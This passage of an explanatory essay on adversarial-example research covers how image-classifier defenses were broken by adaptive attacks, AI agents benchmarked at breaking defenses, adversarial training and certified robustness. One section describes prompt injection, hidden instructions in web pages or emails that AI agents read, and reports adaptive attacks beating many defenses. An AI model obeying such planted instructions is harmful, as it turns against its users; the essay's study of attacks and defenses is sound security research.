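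A version of this denoiser had come first among 107 teams in a defense competition at the 2017 NIPS conference. The organizers ran each entry against 156 attacks submitted by the contestants. This was a very broad test with held-out attacks, but presumably none of them was made for this particular denoiser. A single attack that took the denoiser into account defeated it.

Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow proposed the third defense in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). They trained a model to give similar class scores, or logits, to a picture and its adversarial version, and reported state-of-the-art accuracy under both white-box and black-box attacks. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye tested the released model in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) and found that raising the number of attack rounds from 20 to 100 already did serious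 damage. With up to 1,000 rounds, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer 98.6% of the time. Training had apparently made the loss bumpier around each picture, which slowed the attack but didn't stop it.

Kannan's team accepted the result but said that their published figures came from other, unreleased models. So Engstrom and colleagues refuted the claim only for the released model. They also found that Kannan's team had misused Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's advice to prefer targeted attacks on ImageNet. Kannan's team cited it to justify training on such attacks, but the advice was for attackers, not for people building a defense.

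These three cases don't support the argument equally. Breaking Pixel Deflection required an attack adjusted to its design, and breaking the denoiser required one that included the denoiser in its calculation. A standard attack broke logit pairing when run for long enough, so that case is better evidence for the need to run attacks longer than for the need to know the defense.

### Authors as attackers of their own work

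By 2020, most researchers seemed to have accepted the advice. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by the time they wrote. They then chose thirteen defenses from leading conferences and broke every one. The teams behind twelve of them confirmed the results, and the thirteenth team didn't reply.

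Their abstract implies that all thirteen papers had tried adaptive attacks, but Carlini (2020) says in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that three hadn't. The other ten teams attacked their own defenses and failed to break them, though outsiders could.

One defense, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of a network and was designed to destroy the gradient. Its claimed accuracy with adversarial training was 50.0%, which Tramèr and colleagues reduced to 0.16%. They expected another defense, built from adversarially trained detectors, to hold, and they reduced one version's accuracy only from 55% to 37%. They doubted that anyone could push it much lower, because the design was simple and because doubling the rounds and adding restarts gained them just one more percentage point. A failed attack needs roughly this kind of support before it is strong evidence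 that a defense works.

All thirteen defenses failed, but that rate can't be applied to defenses in general, because Tramèr and colleagues picked papers that illustrated different ideas, though they say they didn't choose among them by result. The study does show that a claim to have tried an adaptive attack can be very weak evidence that a defense works. The defenses' makers had often copied an attack that beat some earlier defense, or combined so many objectives that the attack no longer worked properly. The attacks that succeeded were consistently simpler than theirs.

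Carlini blames incentives as well as difficulty. Someone who has spent six months on a defense gains nothing by breaking it, because conferences rarely accept negative results. Each big machine learning conference was also receiving 50 to 100 defense papers, too many for the few reviewers able to judge them.

All this is a serious problem for Athalye's position if he demands only that authors attack their own work. But he also demands that third parties analyze defenses, and all this supports that demand. Carlini and colleagues thought in 2019 that third-party analysis would remain worthwhile even if every author followed their whole checklist. They counted only one paper re-evaluating old defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.

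### Whether a machine can do the attacking

Tramèr and colleagues rejected the idea that software could replace outsiders where they are scarce. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses, and they wrote that no automated tool, however sophisticated, could ever test a defense comprehensively.

Five years later, Carlini and Tramèr helped test a version of this. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents the code of published defenses and asked them to produce adversarial examples. Together, the agents broke 87% of the defenses that teachers had rewritten as clean exercises, but only 37% of those in researchers' original code. The best single model on the original code, Claude Opus 4, broke 30%. A defense counted as broken if an attack cut its accuracy to less than half, which is much easier than cutting it to 0%.

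An earlier version of the paper, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), describes where the agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 original implementations to run in the required form, obtained gradients for 22 and broke 11. When it had gradients but they were not useful for an attack, it never found the right fix. But much of the difficulty came from outdated software, and no model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library.

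Some of the defenses had published breaks that the models may have read, which could have inflated these scores, but giving an agent the relevant attack paper barely helped. The scores are from 2025 models, and AI has improved a great deal since, so 37% is better read as a lower bound than as a limit. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI research agents found attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, and presents this as a step toward fully automated adaptive testing.

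Tramèr's no-free-lunch argument holds for any fixed attack, since a defender can build a defense that blocks it. It doesn't obviously apply to an agent that reads each new defense and writes a new attack. Human experts do this, and the 2020 paper gives no reason why only humans could.

### Language models

Researchers now apply the same argument to defenses for language models, particularly those against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. *AutoDojo* (2026) cites the 2018 and 2020 work and reports that, across ten defenses and five models, tests with fixed attacks often overstated the protection. It also reports the finding of *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, October 2025) that strong attackers with full knowledge of the defenses got success rates back above 90% against many of them.

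*AgentDyn* (2026) offers some counterevidence. Its hand-made adaptive attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time against GPT-5-mini, 5.6% against GPT-5.1 and 3.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with at most 0.4%, 5.0% and 0.9% for the standard attacks. *AgentDyn* concludes that attacks currently lag behind defenses. That may be right, but by the argument above, these rates only show what one team's attacks could do, and *AgentDyn* itself treats stronger attacks as an open challenge.

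A successful attack on a language model is also harder to define. With an image classifier, anyone can count the wrong labels and check that no color value changed by more than the allowed amount. A language model's answer may be partly harmful, or harmful but useless, and somebody has to judge it. Language models also have no natural equivalent of that allowed amount, called the perturbation budget, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request. This makes it much harder to state a claim about a language model that an adaptive attacker could clearly refute.

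### A claim about image hashes

Athalye has also tested a security claim outside this field. Microsoft's PhotoDNA recognizes known images of child sexual abuse by comparing short numerical codes called hashes. Microsoft had said that nobody could turn a hash back into a picture, but in 2021 Athalye showed that he could recover rough images from the hashes. A finding in 2024 contradicted his result, and another in 2026 supported it. Athalye doesn't link this test to his 2018 argument, though in both cases he tested a confident claim of security by trying to break it.

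## What adversarial training and certificates add

Two of the nine defenses in the 2018 study withstood the attacks, and both are forms of adversarial training. But a defense that survives today's attacks may fail against a better one. Certified defenses remove that doubt with a proof, though they reduce accuracy. Both approaches protect a model only against input changes within a perturbation budget, and some researchers think such budgets have little relevance to real security.

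### Training against the attack

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has changed every picture as harmfully as the budget allows:

θ* = arg min over θ of E[ max over δ of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε.

Here x is a training picture, y is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change, and E is the average over the training data. Researchers call this a min-max problem because the attacker maximizes the loss that the engineer tries to minimize.

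Nobody can solve the attacker's half exactly for a large network, so Aleksander Madry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. In each training step, the program attacks each picture in a batch for several rounds, using the network's current weights. It then computes the loss on the altered pictures with their correct labels and adjusts the weights to reduce it. It attacks the next batch using the new weights. With ten rounds of attack, each training step takes roughly eleven times as much computing as a step of ordinary training.

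Athalye and colleagues list Madry's model at 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, and they couldn't substantially lower the accuracy Madry's team had claimed. They concluded that the method doesn't mask gradients, because the team's evaluation passed all of their checks for masking. That evidence is indirect, since a model can pass the checks and still look more robust than it is. Still, there is some reason to expect less masking here. Carlini and colleagues warn that a network trained against a weak, single-step attack can learn to mask its gradients instead of becoming robust, but this is presumably harder against the many-step attack that Madry's team used in training.

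The other defense that survived, by Taesik Na and colleagues, takes less compute to train. They used an iterative attack to make adversarial examples against one network, then added them to the training data of a second network, whose other adversarial examples came only from single-step attacks. The second network kept 15% accuracy at ε = 0.015, about half the budget in the Madry test. (The text of the 2018 paper gives 16%.) Madry's model keeps over 70% at the same ε. Na's defense survived mainly because he and his colleagues had tested it with a strong attack and claimed very little robustness for it.

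Athalye and colleagues name two limits of Madry's method. Other researchers had found adversarial training difficult on ImageNet, and a model trained only on ℓ∞ changes gains only limited robustness under other distance measures. The first limit has eased. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, includes ImageNet models with 26% to 64% robust accuracy at 4/255. The second limit is harder to overcome, because the network learns only from the kinds of change the training attack makes.

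Researchers also proposed combining four of the broken defenses with adversarial training. At least two of these combinations were no better than adversarial training alone. Adding thermometer encoding made the result worse, and adding PixelDefend left it unchanged.

### AutoAttack, RobustBench and the current figures

Most researchers now test adversarially trained models with AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, one untargeted and one targeted. FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the label. Square uses no gradients and tries random square-shaped changes. A picture counts as correct only if the model gets it right under all four.

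*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) gives an example of how much measured robustness can depend on the attack. One face classifier with a privacy defense kept 88.8% accuracy under the Square attack, 16.9% under FAB and 0.9% under each of the two gradient descent attacks, and it classified no picture correctly under all four.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, excludes defenses that have zero gradients almost everywhere, use randomness, or run an optimization loop before making a prediction. These rules closely match the three kinds of obfuscated gradients in the 2018 paper. Because a defender can design around any fixed set of attacks, RobustBench needs these rules and also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks.

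The best recent result for plain adversarial training is in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025). Their model keeps 74.97% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255 and classifies 95.76% of unaltered pictures correctly. The model that *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists first on RobustBench reaches 73.71% under attack. Robust accuracy has therefore risen by about 28 percentage points since the 2018 study, and against a stronger test, though Wu's model still misclassifies a quarter of the pictures under attack.

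Much of the gain came from more data. Wu and colleagues trained on 50 million generated images mixed with the originals. In a smaller experiment with a weaker attack, their model reached 56.85% robust accuracy when trained only on the original images and 73.77% when nine-tenths of the training images were generated. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 77.16% to 94.40%.

Robust models are still less accurate on unaltered pictures. When *VanillaBench* compared robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of the same design, the robust ones scored 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points lower.

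Two higher figures call for more caution. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) took the 73.71% model and added a step that replaces any internal signal close to its average with that average, which raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28%. But the step has zero slope around the average, much like the rounding classifier, and Amini's team acknowledges that it masks gradients. They report that adaptive attacks reduce the improvement only slightly and that the model also resists black-box attacks better. Still, the gain is only about 1.6 points, so a somewhat better attack could erase it.

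*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a randomized network without adversarial training. The test was a version of AutoAttack for random defenses, which averages the gradient over 20 draws. This is the right kind of first test, but random defenses have a poor track record, and an outside team should attack this one before anyone treats the figure as the new best result.

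### What a certificate guarantees

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated budget alters the model's answer on a given picture. The guarantee covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, and it holds whether or not the model's gradients are useful to an attacker. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly with such a guarantee. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, whereas accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound.

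Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the best-known guarantee of this kind for randomized smoothing in 2019. The defender adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs an ordinary classifier on each, and answers with the most common class. The noise on each color value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the top class has probability p₁ and the runner-up has p₂, no change with an ℓ2 length below

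R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose that σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R ≈ 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof works because a small change to the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap. Even for the worst possible classifier, a shift of length r can lower the top class's probability no further than Φ(1.28 − r/0.5). At r = 0.64 that limit is 50%, and the runner-up could also reach 50%. For any shorter shift, the top class stays ahead.

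In practice, the defender estimates the probabilities from a sample of noisy copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The guarantee also applies only to the majority answer, not to the underlying classifier.

Here ℓ2 length is the ordinary length of the change, not averaged over the color values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 color values, so a length of 0.64 spread evenly comes to about 3 steps out of 255 per value. A change of 8 steps in every value, which the usual ℓ∞ budget allows, has a length of 1.74, so the certificate in the example doesn't cover that budget. To cover it with the same noise, the classifier would have to give the top class on about 99.97% of the noisy copies. That would be difficult, since the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, half the full range from black to white.

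Another family of certificates needs no noise. A network has a Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the length of the change to its input. Take a network with a single output f(x) that chooses between two classes by whether the output is positive or negative. An attacker has to move the output all the way to zero to change the answer, which takes a change of length at least |f(x)|/K. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built large networks with K = 1 out of layers that can't stretch distances. Their best results are:

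| Dataset | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified ℓ2 length | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 0.14 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 0.28 | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 0.42 | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 57.0% | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 41.0% | 1 | 22.4% |

Certified networks now lose only a modest amount of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, but even the largest length in the table is about a quarter of 1.74. On ImageNet they lose a great deal. The undefended Inception v3 gets 78.0% of ImageNet pictures right on its first guess, and one adversarially trained model that Amini and colleagues tested gets 78.9%. The certified networks get 57.0% or 41.0%, depending on which length they were trained for, even with two billion parameters.

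### What Athalye and his co-authors say about proofs

Athalye and colleagues did not judge certified defenses in their 2018 paper. They left out two ICLR papers with proofs and did not say whether that approach is better. In the abstract of the first version, from February 2018, they described the study as covering all the defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 and reported breaking seven of eight. Someone who read only that abstract could have concluded that the certified defenses had failed too, although the body of the same version mentioned the omissions. In the final abstract, they limited the study to white-box defenses without certificates. The count rose to nine because they had added Na's defense, and they reported breaking six completely and one partly.

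In the 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues call provable approaches "preferable to only heuristic ones". This is a joint position that Athalye doesn't repeat in his own writing on defenses. The guide covers provable approaches in one short subsection, and its checklist puts the advice to look into proofs among the items that apply to fewer evaluations.

The guide then lists the drawbacks of proving robustness. Most methods work only on networks designed for them, and checking an arbitrary network of even modest size often takes too much computation. In 2019 the best defenses without proofs also seemed to withstand far larger changes than anyone could certify. Finally, a proof covers only specific images and guarantees nothing about others, so it is weaker than a proof that a cryptographic algorithm is correct.

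The last drawback is less serious for smoothing than it might seem, because the defender can compute a new certificate for each picture that arrives. But the certificate doesn't show whether the model's answer is right. If a model mistakes a cat for guacamole, it can still have a valid certificate that small changes to the picture won't alter that answer.

### The dispute over small changes

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object to the budget itself. They looked for a real system whose attackers would be limited to changes people can't notice, and found no convincing example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past software that recognizes the broadcast, but can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers won't mind. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign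 can knock it over or put a bag over it.

Gilmer and colleagues add that the usual distances are poor measures of what people notice. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but counts as a large change under all of them. Increasing the budget doesn't fix this, because a larger budget also allows obvious changes. They doubt that a stop sign detector should give up accuracy on ordinary signs to gain robustness to tiny changes.

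This objection applies to both adversarial training and certificates. A user can't infer from the 74.97% or from a certificate of length 0.64 how the model handles a shifted, cropped or partly covered picture. A proof guarantees robustness only to the changes that the threat model includes.

Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both this critique and the 2019 guide, in which Carlini and colleagues accept much of the critique. They ask that a defense meant for security model a realistic attacker, and they note that few people have a financial motive to make self-driving cars crash. They reply that a precise budget makes progress measurable. They also argue that failure under a small budget predicts failure against less restricted attackers. This argument is sound if the attacker can set each pixel, but weaker if the attacker can only put stickers on a sign, because that attacker can't make most of the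 changes the budget allows.

The guide also gives two reasons, neither involving an attacker, for studying small changes: to find out how badly a model can fail in the worst case, and to measure how far machine vision is from human vision. Gilmer and colleagues exempt work with such aims from their criticism. The disagreement is therefore mostly about papers that claim to improve security, and Gilmer's team has the better argument about those. By 2022, Carlini was asking "Who even is the adversary here?" in *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* and calling for more attacks and defenses on practical systems, although he named certified robustness on ImageNet as the result that had surprised him most.
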